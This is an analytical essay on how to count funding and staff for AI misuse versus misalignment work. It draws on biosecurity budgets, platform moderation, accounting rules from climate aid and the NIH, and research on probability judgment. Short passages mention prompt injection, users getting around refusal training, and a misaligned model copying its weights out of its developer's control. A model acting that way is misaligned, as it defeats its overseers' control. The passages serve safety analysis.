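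Government totals tend to be broad. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years, or nearly $18 billion a year, for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. Congress didn't grant the request, so the figure doesn't show what the United States spends, but it does show what a government includes in this category. The plan covered vaccines, laboratories and disease surveillance, which protect against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. This breadth is how one country's request could exceed 80,000 Hours' estimate of what the whole world spends on the worst cases.

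In a chart comparing several problems, 80,000 Hours uses funding figures of $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control, which it describes as upper estimates chosen to be conservative. They are conservative for the argument that both problems get far less funding than climate change, because they understate the gap. 80,000 Hours thinks pandemics are at least five times as neglected as climate change however one does the comparison. But upper estimates are not conservative in a comparison of misuse with misalignment, where a high figure for biosecurity makes misuse look less neglected and so favours work on misalignment.

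It is hard to decide how much of this money to count as spending on AI misuse because 80,000 Hours lists the same danger twice. It treats engineered pandemics as one of its core problems and catastrophic AI misuse as a separate, emerging one, though bioweapons are its main concern in both. A pandemic caused by a virus that a terrorist designed with AI would belong under both problems. An analyst who takes the scale of misuse from one profile but leaves all the biosecurity money in the other will make misuse look far more neglected than it is. Someone who counts the whole $10 billion as spending on misuse also has to count the harm from engineered pandemics in which AI plays no part.

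If AI accounts for half the danger of engineered pandemics (an invented figure), an analyst can reasonably count half the harm and half the money under misuse. Since S and R both fall by half, the value of the next dollar is the same as it would be if engineered pandemics were a single problem. This works only if S and R cover the same harm.

The test of whether the work would happen without AI gives odd results in biosecurity. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps against AI misuse, but the need for it was clear long before people worried about chatbots. In 2006, for example, *The Guardian* ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post. Other measures that 80,000 Hours recommends, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air in buildings, would be worth having even if AI had never been invented. A narrow count leaves out all these measures, though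 they may be the best protection against an AI-designed virus.

The amount that remains can be very small. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that OpenAI committed $1 million in grants to 14 organisations, or about $71,000 each if divided evenly. One of them, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is working on ways for experts in different countries to share information about biological threats from AI. Each organisation could also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits could therefore be worth up to $14 million at OpenAI's prices, and including them could make the funding total up to 15 times as large.

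### Trust and safety

Online platforms employ many more people to deal with abuse than work in the whole AI safety field. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent about $5 billion on this in the previous year. Shou Zi Chew told the same hearing that TikTok had 40,000 trust and safety staff and expected to spend over $2 billion in 2024. Together, the two companies had about 80,000 people doing this work, more than 70 times the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's count of the AI safety field.

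Both executives were answering senators who accused them of failing to protect children, so they had an incentive to use a broad definition. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their human moderators for EU languages, which gives narrower figures. In the first reports, in 2023, TikTok listed 6,125 people and X listed 2,294. The TikTok figure is less than a sixth of the number Chew gave a few months later. It leaves out moderators for other languages, as well as trust and safety staff who write rules, build detection software and respond to the police.

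Nearly all of this work would exist without AI. Platforms removed scams, harassment and propaganda long before image generators made them easier to produce. A moderator who deletes a fake video usually doesn't need to know how it was made, so companies have little reason to record how much of the work AI causes. An analyst who is ranking everyday abuse should still count a fair amount of this work. If classmates spread a sexual deepfake of a woman, she benefits when a platform removes it, whatever the moderator's job title.

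Content moderation is less clearly connected to catastrophes. Someone who wants to release a virus doesn't need to post about it, and moderators mostly act after something has appeared in public. Removing sexual deepfakes has no visible effect on the chance of an engineered pandemic. Neither does stopping most fraud, except perhaps where the proceeds would fund something worse.

Propaganda is the best candidate for an exception. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which 80,000 Hours cites, 1,345 AI researchers gave their views on several possible harms. 86% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, 79% about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale, and 73% about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about a harm because it would be disastrous or because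 it is likely. False information is already common, so the survey doesn't show that researchers expect it to cause a catastrophe.

Propaganda could still help a small group take power or push two countries towards war. An analyst who includes those outcomes should count some of the work against propaganda, but only a small share. A platform's owner also controls its moderators and could use them to silence opponents, so moderation might also help a small group take power.

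The work of AI companies' own abuse-prevention teams has a much stronger claim to count as work on catastrophic misuse. These teams can see what people ask a model to do, and can close an account before any harm occurs. Methods that link a fraudster's accounts could also reveal someone who spreads suspicious questions about viruses over several accounts. The overlap is only partial, because a company can learn from the many fraudsters it sees but encounters few or no real bioterrorists. It seems fair to count a substantial share of this work under catastrophic misuse, and close to none of ordinary platform moderation.

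The number of people working on misuse at AI companies is the hardest to find. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models, but neither seems to publish how many staff do this work or what it costs. McAleese's estimates for the companies cover technical safety research instead. A few hundred people working on misuse at these companies would be far more relevant to whether AI misuse is neglected than the 80,000 at Meta and TikTok.

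### Dividing the OpenAI Foundation's programme

Some budgets combine all these kinds of work. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation runs a programme called AI Resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In mid-2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme, but it did not break the total down by area.

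Suppose each area gets a quarter. This is an invented split, but it shows how much the answer depends on the rule:

| What counts as misuse | Misuse, $m | Misalignment, $m | Neither, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the biological work | 16 | 33 | 81 |
| All of the biological work | 33 | 33 | 65 |
| Biological work and cybersecurity | 65 | 33 | 33 |
| Those two and work on young people | 98 | 33 | 0 |

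Misuse gets half as much as misalignment under the strictest rule and three times as much under the loosest. (Amounts are rounded.) Someone ranking catastrophes could defend either of the first two rows by arguing that cyberattacks alone are unlikely to be catastrophic. The reason for counting only half the biological work is that the foundation wants to prepare society for natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones, according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). Zaremba's plans include protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which would help with both.

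The last row probably counts too much as work on misuse. Zaremba's plans for young people concentrate on research into how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. A chatbot that makes a teenager lonelier may do serious harm, but usually nobody intended it. Grants to stop people making sexual deepfakes of children would count, but we can't tell whether there are any without a breakdown.

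The misalignment column is also uncertain. Cybersecurity includes preparing for new security problems that AGI brings, and AI systems acting on their own could cause some of these. The model safety money will pay for independent institutions that evaluate models, and these may test for both misuse and misalignment.

Headline figures for the foundation can be much larger. Taylor announced at least $1 billion over the following year, but that also covers curing diseases, jobs and community programmes. The foundation's $25 billion commitment combines AI resilience with curing diseases and has no fixed end date. The programme's scope has also changed to include cybersecurity, which was on Zaremba's later list but not on Taylor's list of initial areas in March. An analyst tracking misuse funding over time could see a sudden rise in spending on AI resilience when part of the apparent increase came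 from this wider scope.

### From the narrowest total to the broadest

The following table starts with AI-specific security work and adds general work in stages. It values Chaver's FTEs at $500,000 each and assumes that Gartner's total for information security includes its figure for securing AI.

| Work added | Amount, $bn a year | Year | Source | Running total, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure security | 0.025 (40–60 FTEs) | 2026 | Chaver | 0.025 |
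| AI application security | 0.5 | 2026 | Gartner | 0.5 |
| Other spending on securing AI | 2.3 | 2026 | Gartner | 2.9 |
| Work relevant to worst-case pandemics | 1–10 | 2024 | Lewis, reported by 80,000 Hours | 4–13 |
| Safety at Meta and TikTok | 7 | 2023 and 2024 | Company statements to the US Senate | 11–20 |
| All other spending on disease outbreaks | 120–129 | 2024 | 80,000 Hours | 140 |
| All other information security | 245 | 2026 | Gartner, reported by Software Strategies Blog | 385 |

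The broadest total is about 15,000 times the narrowest. The last two rows account for nearly all of the difference, and they should also be discounted the most. Mixing figures from different years adds some error, but it is trivial compared with the effect of choosing which rows to include.

Analysts can pick the rows of the table that fit their question. An analyst ranking catastrophes could count the first row, the pandemic row and little else, for a total of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion, nearly all of it biosecurity. Someone ranking everyday abuse would drop the pandemic money and keep a good part of the spending on platforms and information security, which could easily total tens of billions. Both totals leave out the AI companies' own abuse-prevention teams and the staff who train their models to refuse harmful requests.

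## Assigning robustness research and other work that serves both

A count of alignment work and a count of misuse work could both include the staff who train a company's models to refuse harmful requests. Both could also include many robustness researchers, who try to keep a model's behaviour reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile.

Suppose a company has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If a criminal tries to get around the refusal, a robust model will keep refusing. Now suppose a business uses the same model to run a warehouse, where it meets conditions that never came up in training. A robust model will still do what the business intended. The first benefit reduces misuse and the second reduces misalignment, but the technical problem is similar because in both cases the model has to behave properly on inputs unlike those it learned from.

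Robustness research doesn't divide very well into work on misuse and work on misalignment according to whether the difficult input comes from an attacker. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted 131 papers on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them, and 217 on coping with conditions outside the training data. This division would assign the 131 to misuse and the 217 to misalignment. But an attacker can make an assistant act against its own user, as in prompt injection, so resistance to attackers also prevents some misalignment. And a paper on helping an image classifier cope with fog may have little to do with either risk.

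Language models make the division harder still. If someone tricks an image classifier into calling a cat a dog, the attack clearly worked, but with a chatbot, a researcher first has to decide whether the answer was harmful. The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that alignment and robustness are "inherently entangled" because measuring a chatbot's robustness involves the same ambiguities as measuring its alignment.

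Several other kinds of work serve both purposes, though not always equally:

- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something like break into a computer network. A model that can do this is more useful to a criminal, and also more dangerous if it acts against its developer's wishes.
- Usage monitoring can catch a fraudster who asks a model for scam emails. It can also catch a model that does something nobody asked for.
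- Protecting a model's weights keeps them from thieves, and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of its developer's control.

### How much safety research is robustness work

The choice of accounting rule matters more when there is a lot of shared work. Nobody has published a good estimate of the money spent on robustness, but several groups have counted papers.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treated robustness as one of the three areas. Its researchers searched for papers by keyword, using terms for hostile inputs and unsafe exploration. They left out "distributional shift", the usual term for a change from the conditions a model trained in, because people use it throughout machine learning. This was a sensible way to avoid irrelevant papers, but it probably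 made robustness research look more concerned with attackers than it is.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, to include safety, security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety*, which has newer figures, reports 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. These are 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide.

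A narrower definition gives far fewer papers. To show that AI safety research ignores harm to Black communities, Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva limited safety to work on highly capable systems and found 2,182 papers. About a quarter of them, 549, fall in a group for robustness and defence. Most of that group is red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and only 127 papers are on adversarial robustness.

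| What counts as safety research | Papers | Share of all 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Silva classified as safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The same without adversarial robustness | 2,055 | 3.0% |
| The same without red-teaming either | 1,633 | 2.4% |

Leaving out robustness therefore reduces the safety share by a quarter if red-teaming counts as robustness research, and only a little if it doesn't. Grouping the two is reasonable because red-teaming finds the weaknesses that robustness research is meant to fix.

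The effect is larger if we start from a broad definition. Silva counted robustness as safety for language models and AI agents, but as "reliability" for narrower systems such as image classifiers. An earlier study's definition of safety included all robustness research. Silva's classifier sorted 1,882 of that study's safety papers into safety (27%), reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%). Counting the reliability papers as safety would more than double the number that qualify. But not all the reliability papers are about robustness, since that class also includes research on uncertainty and on explaining a model's decisions.

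These counts come from a classifier that used only titles and abstracts, although a second language model put 85% of papers in the same topic group. The counts also leave out the large amount of safety work that companies never submit to conferences. A paper can take anything from a student's spare time to millions of dollars in computing, so a quarter of the papers could easily account for a tenth or half of the money.

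### Four accounting rules

An analyst could handle a shared project in at least four ways:

- **Main purpose:** count all of it under the risk it mainly addresses.
- **Fractions:** divide its cost between the two risks.
- **Full counting:** count its whole cost under both.
- **Third category:** list it separately and leave it out of both totals.

Suppose the world spends $100 million on work that only reduces misuse, $100 million on work that only improves alignment, and $200 million on work that does both. (These numbers are invented.)

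| Rule | Misuse, $m | Alignment, $m | Listed separately, $m | Misuse to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, judged to be misuse | 300 | 100 | 0 | 3:1 |
| Main purpose, judged to be alignment | 100 | 300 | 0 | 1:3 |
| Fractions, half each | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1:1 |
| Full counting | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1:1 |
| Third category | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1:1 |

The main-purpose rule is simple and ensures that the totals add up to the money spent. McAleese's headcount works this way, giving each organisation one category. But the rule's result can change from 3:1 to 1:3 depending on how the work's purpose is judged, and many of the people doing the work would say they had both purposes in mind. Someone can therefore make alignment look more neglected by assigning robustness to misuse, or less neglected by assigning it to alignment.

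Full counting makes the category totals add up to $600 million, though only $400 million was spent. That would be a serious error in a budget, but it is less of a problem for judging neglectedness, where R is supposed to measure how much effort already goes towards reducing a harm. If a robustness project makes a model harder for criminals to exploit, also helping the model behave in a warehouse doesn't reduce that benefit. Splitting the project in half would therefore understate the effort on both harms. The analyst has to avoid adding the two totals together.

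Putting work that serves both in a third category is the most honest way to present the data, since readers can apply their own rule for assigning it. But someone who uses only the misuse total will think that misuse gets $100 million, when $300 million of work reduces it. If returns are logarithmic and k is fixed, the next dollar will look three times as valuable as it is.

Each of these rules in effect gives a dollar of shared work two weights, one for how much it does against misuse and one for how much it does for alignment, each compared with a dollar of dedicated work. The main-purpose rule sets one weight to 1 and the other to 0. An equal split sets both to a half, full counting sets both to 1, and putting shared work in a third category sets both to 0 when calculating R. The analyst can also choose values in between, such as 0.9 and 0.3 if shared work is nearly as good as dedicated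 work against misuse but only about a third as good for alignment. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because they describe what the work achieves rather than who paid for it.

Three of the rules give a 1:1 ratio here only because the dedicated budgets are equal. If alignment-only work fell to $50 million, the ratio of misuse to alignment would be 2:1 with a third category, 1.33:1 with an equal split and 1.2:1 with full counting. The ratio moves closer to 1:1 as more of the shared work is credited to both fields.

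The weights also affect what a funder should do next. Suppose misuse and misalignment have the same scale and tractability. If a dollar of shared work does as much for each risk as a dollar dedicated to that risk, the next dollar of shared work is worth twice as much as a dedicated dollar. If it does half as much for each risk, it is worth the same. A funder who asks only which risk is more neglected could miss shared work, which may be the best option.

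### How donors count climate aid

Governments have faced the same problem with foreign aid, where one project can serve several goals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has donors score each project with "Rio markers", named after the UN's Rio conventions on the environment. Climate is a principal objective if it is fundamental to the project's design or motivation. It is a significant objective if the donor explicitly states it but has another main reason for the project.

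The OECD gives one score to the whole project, and cautions that the markers don't track exact amounts of climate finance. Countries must convert the scores into amounts of money when they report to the UN. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) describes how 30 donors do it. Twenty of them mainly use fixed percentages. Nearly all of these count the full cost of a project with a principal climate objective, though Switzerland counts 85%.

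Countries disagree much more about significant objectives. Most count between 30% and 50% of the cost, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count all of it. After spending $10 million on such a project, Canada would normally report $3 million of climate aid, Germany $5 million and Poland $10 million.

Some donors estimate the climate share of each project instead, and tend to get lower figures. For projects with a significant objective, Finland's most common share is 20% for adapting to climate change and 10% for reducing emissions. The most common shares at France's development agency are 22% and 23%, respectively. This suggests that 50% is often too high and that 100% nearly always is, although the countries may be funding different kinds of projects. An analyst who gives robustness research a standard weight of one half could make the same mistake, so it would be worth checking a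 sample of projects before choosing a weight.

Some projects serve both climate goals. Restoring a coastal forest, for example, might absorb carbon and protect a town from storms. Donors that use fixed percentages most commonly take the higher of the project's two scores and apply the percentage once, so the project never counts for more than it cost. If one goal is principal and the other significant, several EU countries report the full amount under the principal goal instead of under a separate cross-cutting heading. Climate donors therefore combine fractions, assignment by main purpose and a separate category for projects that serve both goals.

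Critics worry about how the scoring changes over time. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that the share of government-to-government aid with a climate marker has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009. Some of this is probably a real shift towards climate projects. But Development Initiatives also found substantial evidence that countries had changed how they report aid, and it cites a study in which projects were relabelled as climate finance halfway through. Robustness research would be equally easy to relabel if funders became more interested in alignment.

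### How the NIH counts medical research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, uses full counting when it reports its spending under 332 categories of diseases, conditions and research areas. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) explains that the categories are not mutually exclusive, so the amounts don't add up to the agency's total funding. NIH doesn't set its budget by category.

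For most categories, software compares a project's text with a list of relevant terms and, if enough match, counts the project's full cost toward the category. The National Academies' *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025) gives the example of a trial treating severe weight loss in people with breast cancer, which might count under breast cancer, cancer, clinical trials, women's health and cachexia, the medical term for the weight loss. Adding up the categories for cancers that only women get would overestimate the total, because many grants study more than one of these cancers.

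Women's health was an exception to the automatic system. Staff chose the projects by hand and could count part of a grant, but each institute had its own approach. NIH put women's health at about 10% of its spending. A National Academies committee read the public descriptions of the grants and estimated 8.8% for 2013 to 2023 and 7.9% for 2023 alone.

Double counting across categories can't explain this difference, because it doesn't inflate any single category. The committee found many grants in the women's health category that didn't seem to be about women's health. It couldn't divide grants by topic either, so its own figure is also imprecise. For AI projects too, deciding whether a project belongs in a category can matter as much as deciding how to divide it between categories.

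The committee suggested giving each grant weights that add up to its actual cost, so that the category totals would add up to the real budget. This fractional rule makes sense for Congress, which wants to know where the money went. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know how much research already helps with a disease, because a discovery about two cancers can be as useful for each as a discovery about only one.

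NIH has made other changes instead. NIH (2025) switched women's health to the automatic system and acknowledged that the old method had overcounted some projects. It stopped publishing the old figures alongside the new ones because they weren't comparable. NIH (2026) changed its method again to reduce double counting across certain funding sources, and warned that some apparent cuts in 2025 were only changes in accounting. It also recalculated the previous two years for categories that changed by 2% or more. Anyone who revises a count of AI safety spending should also recalculate earlier years, or readers may mistake the effect of the new method for a change in spending.

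Even a perfect division of the money wouldn't show whether the research helps. For *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy*, three senior psychiatrists rated 428 schizophrenia projects funded by one NIH institute. All three thought 71% of the projects were very unlikely to improve patients' lives within 20 years. Twenty years is a harsh limit for basic science, which can take longer, and the reviewers agreed little on which projects were likely to help. Still, the ratings are a good reason not to assume that every dollar in a category reduces the harm the category is named after.

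### When work on one risk makes the other worse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, writing about AGI, argue that much alignment research may make misuse more likely.

The simplest form of the argument, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung attribute to Friederich, is that a fully aligned AGI will by definition try to do whatever its operators want, however terrible. But they don't think the danger follows from the meaning of "aligned". An AGI could in principle be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, and then there would be nobody to use it against. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans reliably.

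It may also matter whether an AI system's goals change when its operators' goals do. A system that keeps adjusting to what its operators want is more useful to a misuser, who can give it new orders as a plan develops. A system whose goals match its operators' goals now but stay fixed is less useful to a misuser, but it may become misaligned as the operators' goals change.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the case is, if anything, stronger for techniques that developers actually use. Training with human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, and therefore more useful to someone with bad aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this. They argue that a model without any training in helpfulness would have been much less dangerous in the first place.

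The other route to misuse is through the people who build the system. They can use the same techniques to give a model harmful goals, and so can a government that controls them or a thief who has stolen the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the inventors of constitutional AI, a method in which a model provides feedback in place of people, admitted that it could make harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find a similar problem with corrigibility. Many alignment researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct its goals, so that people can fix mistakes. But this would also let an operator replace the system's goals with worse ones.

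Other approaches need not have this drawback. They consider robustness research one of the better candidates because it tries to make a model's behaviour more stable rather than change what it does. They still see a possible problem, since nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system if its original goals were wrong. They also favour AI control and what they call "uniform improvements", which reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as independent risk assessments before a system's release, clearer liability for harm, and less racing between developers.

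They acknowledge that their argument is speculative. It covers only a few techniques in a fast-changing field, and they don't conclude that people should stop working on alignment. How much alignment funding adds to misuse risk also depends on what would happen without it. A model with no alignment training would be hard to misuse, but companies will make their models helpful whether or not a philanthropist funds alignment research. A grant for detecting hidden goals may therefore add very little to misuse risk, while a grant for making models follow instructions more precisely may add more. If so, much of the added misuse risk comes from the product training that a narrow count of alignment work already leaves out.

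A count of resources usually assumes that no project makes a risk worse. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, some projects should have negative weights. In the invented example, full counting gives misuse and alignment $300 million of effort each. If the two risks have equal scale and tractability, the next dollar is worth the same on either side. Now suppose that every dollar of alignment-only work undoes 20 cents' worth of work against misuse. The $100 million of alignment-only work then cancels $20 million of the effort against misuse, leaving $280 million.

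With logarithmic returns, this makes the next dollar against misuse worth about 7% more. The next dollar of alignment-only work is worth about a fifth less, because the analyst has to subtract the damage it does on the misuse side. The two were tied before, but the dollar against misuse is now worth over a third more than the alignment-only dollar, even though spending hasn't changed. The 20 cents is a guess, and the right figure is probably close to zero for some alignment work, but leaving it out means guessing that it is zero for all alignment work.

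## Comparing the two categories under several boundaries

An analyst who has totals for both categories can test how much the ranking depends on where the boundaries are. For misuse, the narrow total, which covers AI infrastructure and application security, is about $0.5 billion a year. Adding work relevant to worst-case pandemics and other spending on securing AI gives a middle total of $4 billion to $13 billion. Counting general budgets in full gives a broad total of $385 billion.

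For misalignment, the narrow total is PierreChuzeville's $0.22 billion of "strict" AI safety funding in 2025. The broad total is the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list may give in 2026. This includes some work on misuse and leaves out most government and investor money. That omission could be large, since according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, and venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

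If misuse and misalignment have equal scale and tractability, the value of the next dollar depends only on the resources already devoted to each. The resource ratio in the table below is funding for work on misuse divided by funding for work on misalignment. The next dollar does more good against misalignment when the ratio is above 1 and against misuse when it is below 1.

The adjusted ratio also allows for the extra harm that a broader category contains. Nobody has measured this harm for any of these boundaries, so the scales are invented:

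- Narrow misuse and narrow misalignment each have a scale of 1.
- Middle misuse has a scale of 2, because it adds engineered pandemics in which AI plays no part.
- Broad misalignment also has a scale of 2, because its funders pay for work on other AI risks.
- Broad misuse has a scale of 1,000, because it takes in crime, computer intrusion and disease of every kind.

| Misuse / misalignment | Resource ratio | Better use of the next dollar, equal scales | Adjusted ratio | Better use of the next dollar, widened scales |
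|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow / narrow | 2.3 | Misalignment | 2.3 | Misalignment |
| Narrow / broad | 0.27 | **Misuse** | 0.54 | **Misuse** |
| Middle / narrow | 18–59 | Misalignment | 9–30 | Misalignment |
| Middle / broad | 2.2–7.0 | Misalignment | 2.2–7.0 | Misalignment |
| Broad / narrow | 1,750 | Misalignment | 1.8 | Misalignment |
| Broad / broad | 208 | Misalignment | 0.42 | **Misuse** |

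Misalignment ranks first in most of the table, and bold entries mark the exceptions. With equal scales, misuse ranks first only if the analyst counts misuse narrowly and misalignment broadly. Widening the scales also puts misuse first when both counts are broad.

The second reversal depends on the invented scale of 1,000 for broad misuse. The two categories would tie at a scale of about 416. Someone who cares mainly about human extinction might give ordinary crime and disease much less weight and choose a scale of 10. Misalignment would then lead by a factor of 175 using the narrow misalignment total, or 42 using the broad one.

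As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours considers a lead of up to about a factor of 30 more of a close call, and is reasonably confident about a factor of 100 or more. Only two leads in the table exceed 100, and both combine the broad misuse total with equal scales, which means they count money for a broader range of misuse than they count harm for. When the scales cover the same range as the money, every lead in the table is a close call.

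### The break-even share

Analysts who count only a share of general budgets may still disagree about how large that share should be. It can help to calculate the share at which the two categories tie, then ask whether the true share is likely to be higher or lower.

Let R_0 be narrow spending on misuse, C a general budget such as information security, and f the share of C that counts as work on misuse. The resources for misuse are then R_0 + fC. Let R_ma be the resources for misalignment, and let S_mu and S_ma be the scales of misuse and misalignment. If both are equally tractable, the next dollar does the same amount of good in each when

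S_mu/(R_0 + fC) = S_ma/R_ma.

Rearranging gives R_0 + fC = S_mu·R_ma/S_ma. Subtracting R_0 and dividing by C gives the break-even share:

f = (S_mu·R_ma/S_ma − R_0)/C.

Here S_mu includes only harm from AI misuse, because fC includes only the work that reduces that harm. If tractability differs, the analyst can multiply each scale by its own k.

Suppose the two problems are equal in scale, misalignment gets $1 billion, dedicated misuse work gets $0.3 billion, and the general budget is $200 billion. Misuse then needs another $0.7 billion, or 0.35% of the general budget, to match misalignment. The next dollar does more good against misalignment if more than 0.35% of that budget counts as work on misuse, and more good against misuse if less than 0.35% does.

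The sourced figures lead to a similar result. Software Strategies Blog reports that the latest forecast for information security spending in 2026 is $247.5 billion. Subtracting the $0.5 billion already counted in the narrow misuse total makes C $247 billion.

| Misalignment resources | Scale of misuse relative to misalignment | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.22bn (2025) | 1 | None: misalignment already leads |
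| $0.57bn (2025) | 1 | 0.03% |
| $1.85bn (2026) | 0.5 | 0.17% |
| $1.85bn (2026) | 1 | 0.55% |
| $1.85bn (2026) | 2 | 1.3% |

With equal scales and the 2026 total, the break-even share is 0.55%, which falls between the earlier guesses of 0.1% and 1% for the share relevant to catastrophes. The next dollar does more good against misuse if the share is 0.1%, and against misalignment if it is 1%.

The answer is clearer for everyday abuse, where a larger share of the budget counts. If that share is 10%, misuse must have about 14 times the scale of misalignment for the two to tie. Everyday harm from misuse could well be that much larger, since fraud is so common, but an analyst would have to argue for it.

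The break-even share depends little on the size of the general budget. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast $240 billion in information security spending for 2026, and using that older forecast changes the share from 0.55% to 0.56%. The share depends much more on the year used for the misalignment total. With Manifund's figures for 2025, it is 0.03%, even if C is reduced to the $213 billion that Gartner projected for that year. Most of the rise to 0.55% comes from the expected growth in AI safety funding.

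### How listing risks changes estimates of their scale

So far, scale has been a fixed input. But analysts have to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by judgment, and experiments show that people's judgments depend on how the possibilities are divided.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) argues that different descriptions of the same event can lead people to judge its probability differently. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22%, and from any other natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants put the chance of death from a natural cause at 58%, although this covers the same deaths. Psychologists call listing the parts of a category in this way "unpacking".

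Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, because three of them were now named. The estimated probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

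In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians each judged the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living for longer than that. The average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive his stay in hospital or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. People therefore seem to overestimate the probability of the possibility a question specifies when it leaves several alternatives unspecified.

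Unpacking also affected people's recommendations. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

Later research supports part of this. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports an unpacking effect in all three of its cases with several possible diagnoses, whether people answered with words or numbers. But Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples had no effect, and listing unusual ones lowered people's estimates. In a related experiment, students thought "death from a natural cause" was more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". They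 may have thought mainly about the listed examples instead of adding them to the causes they would have thought of anyway.

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz's *A note on superadditive probability judgment* identified further exceptions, in which people's probabilities for all the possibilities add up to less than 100%. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* describes a replication in which people judged an outcome less likely when they saw several separate probabilities instead of a single total. Participants who mentioned the total when explaining their answers didn't show this effect. A longer list of risks therefore may not always make a category look larger.

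A related problem is partition dependence, in which people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever possibilities the analyst lists. Fox and Clemen found this in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, and suggest that people start by giving every possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting probability for each possibility would therefore fall from about a half to about a seventh if the list grew from two possibilities to seven.

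Fox and Rottenstreich tested this in 2003 by changing only the wording of a question. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across three questions like this, 49% of people who saw the second wording gave the answer implied by an equal split over the longer list (one in seven, in this example), compared with 19% of those who saw the first.

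Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were generally smaller:

| Question | Average with two possibilities suggested | Average with more suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 32% | 27% |
| Will a particular applicant get a job offer? | 60% | 48% |
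| Will IBM's share price rise the most out of 30 companies? | 20% | 18% |

The difference for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance. The wording also made no clear difference when people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM came first. About 21% took the bet with the first wording and 24% with the second, compared with 23% and 11% for a similar bet on General Motors in 2003. But some participants in 2003 won real money based on their choices, while everyone in the replication received a fixed payment. It is still unclear how often partition dependence changes decisions as well as estimates.

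None of these experiments were about AI, but the effect could be fairly strong there. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* predicts more partition dependence when people know less about a question, and cites supporting results. Very few people have good evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Suppose a survey asks experts to divide the total risk between misuse and misalignment. Experts who split it equally give each 50%. A second survey divides misuse into terrorism, fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks and seizures of power, but leaves misalignment as one item. Experts who split the risk equally among these six items give misalignment 17% and misuse a total of 83%.

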